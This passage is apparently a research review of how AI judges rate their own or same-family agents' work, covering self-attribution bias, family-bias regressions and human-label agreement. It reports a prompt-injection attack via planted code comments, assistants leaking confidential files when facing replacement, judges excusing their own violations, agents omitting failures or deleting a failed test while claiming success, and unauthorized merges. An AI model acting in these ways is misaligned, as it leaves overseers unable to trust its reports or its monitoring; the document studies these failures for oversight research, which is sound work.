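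In a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99, so the judge ranked about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (about 8 in 100) when the model rated its patch in the next turn, and to 0.89 (about 11 in 100) when it rated the patch in the same turn.

The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working patches. An equal increase in all the ratings could not have caused the drop in AUROC, because AUROC depends only on their order. In an invented example, three working patches get ratings of 8, 9 and 9 in a fresh context, and three failing patches get 2, 4 and 7. The working patch has the higher rating in all nine pairs of a working and a failing patch, so the AUROC is 1. When the model rates the same patches as its own work, the working patches keep their ratings, and the failing ones rise to 5, 7 and 10. The working patch now has the higher rating in only six of the nine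 pairs, so the AUROC falls to 0.67. If a developer sends every patch rated below 6 to a human reviewer, the reviewer sees two of the three failing patches in the first case and one in the second.

Part of the difference may come from the scale, since a patch already rated 9 has almost no room to rise. The practical result is the same, because a judge has to catch the bad work. The starting value of 0.99 also suggests that these patches were easy to tell apart, and violations in real transcripts will often be harder to recognize.

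For the second set, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code files that looked like notes from the project's maintainer. The comments encouraged insecure programming, such as building a database query from unchecked user input. This attack is called prompt injection because it slips instructions into material the model reads while it works. The researchers kept only the patches where the model followed the planted comment, so every patch in the set contained a security flaw and deserved a high risk score.

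Models gave these patches lower risk scores and approved them more often when the patches appeared as their own. In one setting, approval became five times as likely. Since an approval rate can't exceed 100%, the model must have approved at most 20% of these patches in a fresh context. If it approved 10% of them there, its recall (the share of these patches it didn't approve) would fall from 90% to 50% when they appeared as its own.

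The planted comment could also have affected the rating directly. A model that writes and rates a patch in one reply still has the comment in its context, and a note from a supposed maintainer might make the flaw look acceptable. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the increase in approvals was largest in the previous-turn format, and the bias was much weaker when models rated other models' patches in that format.

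### Leaked documents and scam emails

The email tests used scenarios from earlier research by Lynch and others, in which an AI assistant handles a company's email and learns that the company plans to replace it. The assistant can forward confidential files, such as documents from a defense contractor, to people outside the company. Khullar and colleagues had models rate how risky these leaks were.

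Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a genuine leak a risk score of 9 or 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. These reversals were not typical, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. Random variation between ratings can't explain this difference, because it would make a fall from 10 to 0 about as common as a rise from 0 to 10.

These cases also show why an average shift can be misleading. Suppose a model gives each of 100 leaks a score of 9 in a fresh context, but in its own conversation gives five of them a 0 and the rest a 9. The average falls by only 0.45 points, even though the judge misses five serious violations.

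Another 200 computer-use scenarios were entirely off-policy, meaning the models had not generated the actions they rated. Half involved phishing or scam emails, and the rest included fake technical support, malware pop-ups and some legitimate system notifications. Ratings still shifted, so an inserted history can be enough to cause the bias in some settings.

Some models refused to accept that they had taken the harmful action, or replaced it with a safer one. Khullar and colleagues left these cases out because there was no second rating of the same action to compare. But a model that objects to an action attributed to it is not being lenient about that action, so leaving out the objections probably makes models look more lenient in these scenarios than they are overall.

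### More reasoning did not help

Khullar and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4 more hidden reasoning, and so more chance to reconsider, did not consistently reduce its bias when it rated insecure code. The bias sometimes weakened, and they suggest this is because long reasoning makes the conversation less like the one in which the model produced the action.

The cause of the bias is unclear. Khullar and colleagues compare it to commitment bias in people, who may keep investing in a failing plan because they chose it. They also suggest that developers train models to behave as coherent agents, and that this coherence distorts a model's later judgment of its own actions. Both ideas fit the results, but the experiments measure only the ratings, so they don't show which mechanism produces them.

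Choosing an answer may be enough to produce the bias. In a simpler test, Khullar and colleagues had models rate every option in a multiple-choice question, pick one, and then rate all the options again. The chosen option's rating rose more than seeing the options a second time would explain. The bias was weaker and less consistent in these question-answering tasks than in the coding tasks.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss the problem

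Before relying on a judge, a developer would normally test it on a fixed set of examples with known answers. These examples usually come from other models or people, so the test is off-policy.

Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own and each other's patches, and measured how much each rating rose from the baseline format to the previous-turn format. The increase was largest when a model rated its own patch, and often disappeared when the patch came from another model. The pattern was similar for short stories that the models wrote in response to moral dilemmas from Reddit.

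This rules out the simplest explanation, that "now rate the code above" is just a gentler request than the baseline. A gentler request would raise the ratings of other models' patches by the same amount. The model must be responding to something in its own text. Khullar and colleagues describe this as a form of recognizing its own answer, but the model may not know that it is the author. As with self-preference, the model could be responding only to text that it finds more predictable.

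A test on fixed patches can therefore give a developer false confidence. In that test, the AUROC in the previous-turn format was 0.99, as high as in a fresh context. The developer might conclude that a follow-up question works well, choose a cutoff that catches 95% of failing patches in the test, and use it on an agent's live work. The AUROC there is 0.92, and the same cutoff will probably catch a smaller share of them.

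The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about which model was the judge. One passage names Claude Sonnet 4, while another says that GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code. If the second description is right, some of the difference between 0.99 on fixed patches and 0.92 on live ones could come from using different judges. The comparison between grids of models doesn't have this problem, because it compares each judge's ratings in one format with the same judge's ratings in the other.

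Presenting a text as the model's own doesn't reliably make the model lenient. Results were mixed for essays about ethical questions, all of them off-policy. In a ranking of ten models by average shift, only three rated essays as less harmful when the essays appeared as their own. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest shift in its own favor, at 0.74 points, while Gemma 3 27B rated essays 2.42 points more harmful when they appeared as its own. The paper's text describes shifts in the model's favor as more common than harsh ones, which is hard to reconcile with the ranking unless the harsh shifts were much larger.

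### What happens in a fresh context

For transcript review, the most important question is whether the model still favors its own actions in a fresh context.

To test whether stated authorship changes a model's ratings, Khullar and colleagues showed models identical insecure patches in the baseline format. They told each model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention the patch's origin. A given model's average scores under these three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The scores fell much further when the patch appeared as part of the model's own conversation.

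A model might also recognize its own work without being told. To check this, we can compare how it rates its own patches and other models' patches in a fresh context, with no mention of the author. The raw scores also depend on how good each author's code is and how strict each judge is, so we need to separate out those effects. Suppose judge *i* gives author *j* a score of *s*ᵢ + *q*ⱼ, where *s* is the judge's generosity and *q* is the quality of the author's code, and adds *b* when it rates its own work. For two models, A and B, the average of the two self-ratings is (*s*_A + *s*_B + *q*_A + *q*_B)/2 + *b*. The average of the ratings they give each other is the same without the *b*, so subtracting it from the self-rating average leaves only the favoritism, *b*.

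For example, model A rates its own patches 7 on average and model B's patches 6, while B rates its own patches 5 and A's patches 6. A seems to favor itself by a point, but B also rates A's patches a point higher than its own. The models' ratings of themselves and of each other both average 6, so there is no favoritism.

In the coding experiments, the baseline scores were about the same whether or not the judge had written the patch. Khullar and colleagues found that the inflation came from the formats that presented the patch as the model's own. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, all eight judges ranked their own unlabeled answers higher than the other judges did. Whether a patch works is a more objective question than which medical answer is best, so a judge's taste has less influence on the score. Many safety violations probably fall between the two in objectivity.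 Deleting a backup without permission is a fairly clear violation, but whether a progress report was misleading can be a matter of judgment.

An easy remedy is to ask for the rating in a fresh context, which avoided most of the bias in these experiments even when the same model was the judge. The transcript reviews in Anthropic's behavioral audit already work roughly this way, so self-attribution bias is a much smaller concern for them than for an agent that approves its own code.

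Developers still have reasons to ask in the same conversation. A follow-up question is easy to add, and it takes less compute because the system can reuse its stored calculations (the KV cache) for text it has already processed. Some safety methods also depend on self-reports, such as "confessions", in which a model reports on its own conduct after finishing a task. Khullar and colleagues advise developers who use such a format not to rely mainly on fixed test examples.

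The bias also matters for research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. A scheming judge might recognize a copy of itself and deliberately cover for it. Khullar and colleagues think it very unlikely that their models were doing this, but the outcome is similar. The judge passes harmful actions because they are its own. This leniency is therefore weak evidence of scheming, and a developer who has ruled out scheming may still have a judge that lets its own violations through.

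### Anthropic's test with author labels

The author-label test that Anthropic cited in defense of its Opus 4.8 audit applies a similar idea to whole transcripts. According to the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a weaker model write synthetic agent transcripts. In some of them, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself more permissions or misleading the user. Anthropic told the judge either that Claude had written the transcript or that another frontier model had, and the judge scored how safely the agent had behaved.

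The system card for Opus 4.8 has more detail on the setup. Anthropic ran four variants, with and without a reminder in the judge's instructions that it was Claude, and with and without reasoning before the score. The cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 repeat the test with newer judges:

| Judge | Extra points for transcripts labeled as Claude's, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when reminded that it is Claude |
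| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four variants |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (earlier version) | Less than 0.1, not statistically significant |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Up to 0.4 in one variant |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None measurable in any variant |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None significant |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1, a clear but small bias |

The strongest judges show little favoritism toward their own actions, but the bias has not declined steadily. Opus 4.7 was more biased than Opus 4.6, and the bias returned in Mythos 5.1 after two models showed no clear bias. The results agree with those of Khullar and colleagues on the narrow point that telling a judge who the author is makes little difference in a fresh context.

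As with the leaked documents, a small average shift could include a few large ones. Clean transcripts can also lower the average shift, because they contain no violation for a judge to excuse. If half the transcripts were clean and their scores didn't change, an average shift of 0.1 overall would be an average of 0.2 for the transcripts with violations.

Anthropic used transcripts from a separate model in its Haiku class, its smallest line, so that no judge would grade its own work. This isolates the effect of the label, but the test can't detect a judge that favors text resembling its own. All the transcripts came from one model, so any leniency toward that model's habits would raise the scores under both labels equally. A judge that recognized the style of a Claude model might also discount a label naming another developer's model, and the two scores would then be close even if the judge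 did favor Claude.

### Longer runs and real misbehavior

Most of the evidence on self-attribution bias comes from single actions, such as one patch or one forwarded email. Khullar and colleagues didn't test long runs, or agents that summarize earlier parts of a conversation to save space. The bias could grow in a long run as the agent's own decisions build up in its context, or fade if the action being judged is hundreds of steps back. The researchers also had few cases in which a model took a seriously harmful action without a scenario designed to provoke it, so the size of the effect in such cases is unknown.

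A test in the Opus 4.8 card is a little closer to real work. Anthropic took transcripts of coding tasks that had partly failed, inserted them as the model's own work, and had a user ask for a summary. For example, some of the code's tests had failed, or the agent had made design decisions without approval. The user never asked whether anything had gone wrong, and in some versions began by praising the work. Opus 4.8 left important events out of its summary in 3.7% of cases, and Mythos Preview did so in 27.6%.

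Without a comparison to a fresh context, we can't tell how much of this was self-attribution bias and how much was a general tendency to leave out bad news. The inserted transcripts were also off-policy and shorter than many of the real runs in which Anthropic sees the problem. In the tests on fixed code patches, the bias was hardest to see under these conditions.

Anthropic's test of leaked answers, in the card for Mythos 5.1, used the models' own live work instead. Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions were in the files, for example in a newer copy of the same software, and checked whether they told the user where their answers came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1% of the time. The rate for Opus 4.8 was lower, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Failing to credit a leaked answer is less serious than hiding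 a failed test, and a model may not classify it as something the user needs to know. But anyone who relied on Opus 4.8's summaries because of the 3.7% figure would probably miss such omissions.

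## Do judges miss more violations by models of their own family?

To detect leniency toward a family's habits, an experiment needs judges from several families to read the same set of outputs, which must also come from several families. Changing the author's name on a transcript, as Anthropic did, can't reveal this leniency.

Raw flag rates can mislead even then. In the invented results below, developers A, B and C each supply one agent and one judge, and every judge reads every agent's transcripts.

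| Share of transcripts flagged | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| Judge B | 14% | 15% | 24% |
| Judge C | 18% | 22% | 25% |

Each of the three judges flags its own agent 3 points less often than it would flag another agent that behaved the same way. This leniency is easier to see in judge A than in judge C, which flags its own agent more than any other because agent C behaves worst and judge C is the strictest.

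Comparing the judges in pairs shows their leniency toward their own agents. Judges A and B flag their own agents at an average rate of 11% and each other's at 14%, and the other two pairs have the same 3-point gap. Khullar and colleagues used this calculation to separate favoritism from generosity and code quality in their patch ratings. A regression makes this comparison for all the pairs at once.

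### The same-family regression

For judge *j* reading an output by model *m*, the regression can take this form:

logit(*p*) = α + *s*ⱼ + *c*ₘ + λ*K*ⱼₘ

Here *p* is the probability that the judge flags the output. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Adding effects on the logit scale cannot produce a predicted rate below 0% or above 100%.

| Term | Meaning | What it removes from the comparison |
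|---|---|---|
| α | Log odds of a flag for one reference judge and one reference model | The overall level of flagging |
| *s*ⱼ | Strictness of judge *j* toward every model | General leniency or harshness |
| *c*ₘ | Conduct of model *m*, as all the judges see it | Real differences in how often models misbehave |
| λ*K*ⱼₘ | *K* is 1 if judge and model share a family and 0 if they don't | Nothing; λ is the quantity of interest |

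A negative λ means that judges flag their own family less often than their strictness and the model's conduct would predict. Same-family leniency and a blind spot that the judge shares with its sibling both produce a negative λ, so λ alone doesn't identify the cause. If every judge in the experiment has that blind spot, λ stays at zero and the regression can't detect the problem, because it only compares judges with each other.

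A negative λ may mean that a judge misses more of its own family's violations, or that it raises fewer false alarms, which would not be a fault. Suppose an agent commits 100 violations in 1,000 runs. Outside judges flag 80 of the violations and 90 clean runs, or 17% of the total, while the family judge flags only 15%. The family judge may have caught 60 violations and raised the same 90 false alarms, or caught the same 80 violations and raised only 70 false alarms because it interprets its sibling's usual behavior more accurately. The regression would give the same λ in both cases, and only human labels could distinguish them.

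### Adding human ratings

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, built human ratings into the equation. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. The same nine models then scored the answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and logical correctness. Three trained annotators scored every answer too, and their average served as the reference. The regression for each score was:

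judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ*H* + γⱼ(own answer) + λ(sibling's answer) + η + error

*H* is the average human score for that answer, and βⱼ measures how closely the judge's scores follow it. δⱼ is the judge's strictness, as in the earlier equation, and η accounts for qualities that judges generally score higher or lower. The equation has no separate term for each model's average quality because *H* measures the quality of each answer. *H* therefore controls for quality, as the Evaluator Quality Baseline did using a third model's wrong answers.

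The last two terms, γⱼ and λ, separate self-bias from family bias. A judge's own answers count only toward γⱼ, so λ measures only favoritism toward other models in its family. Ansari and colleagues couldn't separate the two in their medical study.

In an illustration by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Without the human scores, nobody could tell this bias from a real difference in quality.

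The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and the small Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. Claude and GPT judges also favored other models from their own families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias.

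The effects were small, but so were the differences between models, with most average scores between 0.90 and 1.0. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that a gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be about as large as the self-bias they measured. A bias of that size could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

The human reference is the weak point. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. If *H* is a noisy measure of quality, the regression underestimates β, and some of a good model's real advantage is counted as bias in its favor. This could explain part of the self-bias of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models, but it doesn't explain well why Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored Claude 2, one of the weakest.

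Spiliopoulou and colleagues also replaced the human scores with the average scores of judges from outside the family, and the biases of the GPT and Claude judges remained. Controlling for answer length changed almost nothing. So family bias in quality ratings looks real for GPT and Claude. However, the prompts did not include potentially harmful requests, so the judges were not looking for violations.

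### A child-safety test with three judges

Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) applied the regression to safety verdicts in *CAREBench*, a benchmark of 500 prompts about risks to children. Some prompts come from a person who wants help deceiving or tracking a child, and others from a child who is growing dependent on a chatbot. A good response refuses, calms the situation or points the child toward human help, and the benchmark measures how often a model fails to do this.

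Three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (serious help toward harm). Krishna-Kumar and colleagues first looked for bias by comparing the failure rates that each judge gave to each model. They expected a biased judge to give its own family a lower failure rate than it gave others, but saw no strong pattern like this. This check can easily miss a bias, as the table of invented agents shows. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate, 58.0%, so a GPT-5.4 judge could be quite lenient toward itself and still flag itself more often than it flags any other model.

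Judges were more lenient toward models of their own family in the regression, which covered 7,489 individual verdicts and included separate terms for each judge and each responding model. The same-family coefficient was −0.350, and the probability of a result this strong by chance was about 2 in a billion.

A coefficient in log odds is hard to interpret, but it converts to a flag rate in four steps:

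1. Raise *e* to the power of the coefficient. The result, *e*^−0.350, is 0.705, so the odds of a flag are about 30% lower when judge and model share a family.
2. Choose a starting rate and turn it into odds. If an equally strict outside judge flags 20% of a model's responses, the odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.
3. Multiply the odds by 0.705, which gives 0.176.
4. Turn the odds back into a rate. The family judge flags 0.176/1.176 = 15.0% of the responses.

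The effect depends on the starting rate:

| Outside judge flags | Family judge flags | Difference in points | Share of flags lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 0.6 | 29% |
| 7% | 5.0% | 2.0 | 28% |
| 20% | 15.0% | 5.0 | 25% |
| 50% | 41.3% | 8.7 | 17% |

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues call the effect modest, and it is modest in percentage points, particularly when few responses get flagged. But developers mostly audit their agents for rare violations, and at low rates a judge with this coefficient would raise almost 30% fewer flags than an outside judge. The estimate is fairly precise. The reported probability implies a standard error of about 0.06, so if the outside judge flags 20% of responses, the family judge plausibly flags between 13.6% and 16.5%.

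The same-family pairs in this regression all appear to be models judging their own responses. The published coefficients cover responses from five models: the three judges, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2. Five models, 500 prompts and three judges make 7,500 verdicts, which matches the reported number after allowing for a few missing ones. The benchmark also tested two other models from the judges' families, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but they don't appear among the coefficients. The −0.350 is therefore evidence about how a model judges itself in what amounts to a fresh context, but little evidence about how it judges other models in its family.

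The coefficient of −0.350 also averages over all three judges, so it could result from one judge being very lenient toward itself while the other two were fair.

The regression contains no human labels, so the missing flags could be violations the judges missed or false alarms they avoided. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had parents and a clinical psychologist label 1,021 responses, but they used these labels to calibrate the panel as a whole. With them, they could have compared each judge's errors on its own responses and on other models' responses to determine, at least roughly, which explanation was right.

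### Why the ranking held

The benchmark calculates its published failure rates from a weighted sum of the three scores, with weights of 0.70 for Opus 4.6, 0.25 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Gemini. A response fails if the sum is 1.7 or higher. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose these numbers because they gave the best agreement with the human labels. With these weights, Opus 4.6 nearly decides the result alone. If it gives a response a 2 and the others give it a 1, the sum is 1.40 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.70, and the response fails. If Opus 4.6 gives it a 1, the response passes unless GPT-5.4 gives it at least a 4, or GPT-5.4 gives it a 3 and Gemini a 5.

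If Opus 4.6 judged its own borderline responses leniently, the panel's verdict would usually be lenient too. Opus 4.6 had a published failure rate of 7.0%, the second lowest of the seven models. If the full same-family effect had lowered this figure, dividing the odds of failure by 0.705 would correct it to about 9.7%, still far below the next model, GPT-5.5, at 21.7%.

The regression supports the same conclusion. With Opus 4.6 as the reference model, the coefficient for GPT-5.4's conduct was 1.834, more than five times the same-family effect, and even Gemini's was 0.923. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues recalculated the failure rates without Opus 4.6 as a judge, Opus 4.6 was still among the models with few failures and GPT-5.4 was still among those with many.

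The ranking held because the models' failure rates differed so much. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 failed on 31.9%, 33.1% and 33.6% of the prompts, a spread of less than 2 points. At a true rate of 31.9%, a judge with the average same-family effect would report about 24.8%, a drop of 7 points. A developer that compares its new model with the previous one often sees differences as small as those between these three models.

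### A test that could not have found the bias

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result for mental-health conversations. Eight models played the counselor. GPT-4o-mini played the client, steered the conversation toward harmful replies, and then rated the severity of those replies from 1 to 5, with 2 or more counting as harmful. Because GPT-4o-mini might favor GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model among the counselors, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge all the replies again and calculated how often the two judges agreed about each counselor.

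Lee and colleagues reasoned that favoritism would make the judges agree more often on replies by the OpenAI counselor, GPT-3.5. The judges agreed on 60.3% of its replies and 61.9% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the team concluded that the pattern was absent.

The prediction doesn't follow from the bias, though. If GPT-4o-mini excuses harmful replies by GPT-3.5 that the Gemini judge flags, the two judges will agree less about GPT-3.5. Agreement would rise only if the Gemini judge was more lenient to start with, because GPT-4o-mini's favoritism would then bring the two closer together. Agreement also doesn't show which judge missed a violation.

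The Gemini judge is also from the same family as one of the counselors. In the invented example below, each judge would normally flag 60 of each counselor's 100 replies, and the two judges would agree on 80 of the 100. But for the counselor from its own family, each judge fails to flag 20 harmful replies that it would otherwise flag.

| Counselor | Both flag | Only GPT-4o-mini flags | Only Gemini flags | Neither flags | Agreement |
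|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 60% |

Both judges are heavily biased here. Each flags only 40 replies from the counselor in its own model family, while the other judge flags 60 of that counselor's replies. Yet the judges agree equally often on both counselors, and at a rate close to what Lee and colleagues observed, so their results fit heavy bias and no bias equally well. A more useful analysis would compare how often each judge flagged each counselor, which could be calculated from the same verdicts.

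The comparison with chance has a similar flaw. Lee and colleagues tested whether agreement differed from 50%, but two unrelated judges agree half the time only if at least one of them flags half the replies. If one judge flags 80% of replies at random and the other flags 30%, they agree on 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%. Lee and colleagues reported that the 40.6% agreement on Llama 3.1 was reliably below chance, but it might mean only that one judge was much stricter than the other with that model.

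The benchmark's headline results are no better at revealing leniency, because if GPT-4o-mini doesn't rate a conversation as harmful, the search rewrites the attack and tries again, up to five more times. If a fair judge had an independent 60% chance of flagging each attempt, its chance of flagging at least one of six would be 1 − 0.4⁶, or 99.6%. A lenient judge with a 45% chance per attempt would still reach 97.2%. Real attempts are not independent, but repeated tries will shrink the visible effect of leniency in the same way. In the benchmark, GPT-3.5's failure rate rose from 60.3% on the first attempt to 94.3% after the full search.

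So *MHSafeEval* isn't evidence against *CAREBench*. The *MHSafeEval* data might show whether judges miss more violations by models of their own family, but agreement rates can't. That answer would be more interesting because GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 are different models from the same family.

### Judging by the developer's own rules

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer's model follows these rules according to a judge model from the same developer. The paper argues that this is the least a developer should achieve, since the developer made the rules, the model and the judge.

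Claude, GPT and Gemini models each responded to prompts written to test their own developer's rules, and the same model then judged whether each response complied. All three developers' models failed some of their own responses. Anthropic's passed 81.6%, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models break the rules in normal use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would produce a mix of compliant and non-compliant responses.

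The results also don't show which developer's model behaves best. GPT-4.1 wrote the test prompts, and its trial responses guided their selection, so the prompts may be unusually hard for GPT-4.1. Google's rules were written for Sparrow, a chatbot its researchers described in 2022, not for the Gemini models under test.

Other judges' verdicts on the same responses are more useful as evidence of bias. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged all the models under all three sets of rules. GPT-4.1 was generally the strictest judge and Gemini the most permissive, and two judges' scores for the same model could differ by more than 9 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Gemini each gave their own responses slightly higher scores under their own developer's rules, while Claude was slightly harsher than the other judges under Anthropic's rules.

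The regression needs a term for strictness because GPT-4.1 could favor itself a little and still judge its own responses more strictly than Gemini did. A developer that replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini to avoid self-judging might catch fewer violations. In this study, general leniency affected the pass rates more than favoritism did.

All three judges also made the same mistake on one of OpenAI's rules, which requires a model to help prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice. A user asked for CPR instructions for an unconscious friend while waiting for an ambulance, and Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 all explained what to do. The judges marked all three responses as violations because the instructions were detailed. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule, which the judges followed too literally. This error made the judges too harsh, but an ambiguous rule could also lead judges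 from every family to miss a real violation.

Human labels would not have resolved much here. Three people judged 60 of the responses, and their agreement was close to chance. This is partly because most of the responses were compliant, and chance-corrected measures tend to be low when nearly all the labels are the same. Even so, these labels would be a very unreliable reference for a regression.

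### Siblings and shared mistakes

The best evidence on models from the same family comes from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Human annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie on each of relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve models judged the same pairs, with the answers shown in both orders. For pairs that included an answer from the judge's own family, Mikhailov and colleagues measured family bias by checking whether the judge favored that answer more than the annotators and a group of unrelated judges did.

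In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with an answering model from its own family, the judge favored that model by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The largest bias was GPT-5's preference for answers by GPT-4, which was released more than two years earlier. Only GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B judged their own answers. In the other ten pairings, the judge evaluated a different model from its family, and it favored that model in eight of them.

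Judges didn't always favor answers from their own model family. GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers by 10.0 points but rated GPT-4's answers 7.0 points below the reference. Llama 3.3 70B slightly underrated its own answers. A single "same family" coefficient, as in *CAREBench*, would average over these differences.

The bias was smallest for safety, at 1.7 points on average, compared with 5.7 for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness. This doesn't establish that judges are fairer when they assess harm, because few pairs tested it. The annotators declared a tie on safety in 94.6% of cases, usually because neither answer was harmful, which left a judge nothing to excuse. Only about 120 of the 2,205 pairs had a safer answer, and these were spread over seven languages and many combinations of models.

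*PRIMEAPE* also has evidence that judges share mistakes. Its five most accurate judges, each from a different developer (Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic), agreed with each other more than with the human annotators (0.46 compared with 0.28, corrected for chance). When one of them disagreed with the annotators, another of the five disagreed on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. In 8.9% of cases, all five gave the same verdict and the annotators gave a different one.

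Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because close comparisons are hard for every judge. The annotators may also have made some of the mistakes, since only one person labeled each pair before a second reviewed it. In more than half of the unanimous errors, the judges picked a winner and the annotator saw a tie.

Judges from the same family agreed with each other about as often as judges from different families did (0.30 and 0.29), except for a pair of very similar Llama models (0.64). On these tasks, judges' blind spots seem to be mostly common to language models rather than particular to a family, and a same-family regression would not detect these shared blind spots.

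### The missing test on agents

The judges in these five studies read chatbot answers or short simulated conversations. None of the studies combines agents from several families, judges from several families, and human labels for the violations in the agents' transcripts. With such labels, researchers could fit the regression separately to transcripts with confirmed violations and to clean transcripts. In the first fit, λ would measure the difference in recall between family judges and outside judges, and in the second, the difference in false-positive rates. Splitting the violations by type would also help identify the cause of any difference. A judge that favors its family should excuse many kinds of violation by models in that family. If the cause is a shared blind spot, the judge should miss one or two kinds, such as password guessing, and miss them in other families' transcripts too.

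## How well do AI judges agree with people on agent transcripts?

To measure a judge's recall, researchers need transcripts in which they already know where the violations are. They usually rely on human labels, but people also find agent transcripts hard to label.

One reason is that the transcripts are long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a hacking incident in which agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. A person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, and the evidence of a violation may be a single line. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding session in which an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then gave the user a long list of finished work that included "Integration Tests Converted". The agent had mentioned the deletion in its reasoning just before it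 gave the list.

Some failures only become visible when someone compares several transcripts, as Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. For example, an attacker could split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. Other violations depend on facts outside the transcript. Some agents in Zhang's sessions merged code into a project's main version without authorization, and to label such a case, a reader has to know who could have approved the change and whether they did.

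People can also agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it broke a rule. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 kinds of misbehavior by coding agents. Ordinary programs detect seven, for example by comparing the files before and after a run to see whether the agent deleted any. The other four need a judge model because they involve judgments such as whether the agent changed the computer's setup more than the task required. Readers may disagree, for instance, about whether an agent was careless or sensible to install a software package to run a test.

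More specific rules seem to help people agree with each other. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, every transcript came with its own safety criterion, and two members of the research team agreed on 210 of 216 transcripts, or 97%. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people used a more general standard, judging whether the agent had respected the stated limits on its authority and safety. They agreed on 128 of 160 transcripts, or 80%.

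Disagreement between people limits how well any judge can score. In ForesightSafety-SAGE, two people labeled each of 160 transcripts, and GPT-5.4's verdicts matched 250 of the 320 labels, or 78%. The two people disagreed on 32 transcripts, where any verdict can match only one of the two labels, so a perfect judge would have matched 288 labels, or 90%. Human disagreement doesn't explain all of GPT-5.4's errors, because it gave the opposite label on 19 of the 128 transcripts on which both people agreed.

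### Why 98% agreement can hide a poor judge

Raw agreement makes a judge look good when violations are rare. Zhang studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of them, a rate that depends on AI judges. If people found violations in 2% of a set of transcripts, a judge that flagged none of them would agree with people on 98% of the set.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect by chance:

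κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of transcripts on which the two sides agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged transcripts at its usual rate but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

In this invented example, people found 20 violations in 1,000 transcripts:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
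|---|---|---|---|
| People found a violation | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| People found no violation | 4 | 976 | 980 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

The judge and people both flag 4 transcripts and both pass 976, so they agree on 980 of 1,000, or 98%, but the judge's recall is only 20%. People flag 2% of transcripts and the judge flags 0.8%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.02 × 0.008 + 0.98 × 0.992 = 0.9723. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9723)/(1 − 0.9723), or about 0.28. A judge that passes every transcript also has 98% raw agreement, but its kappa is 0.

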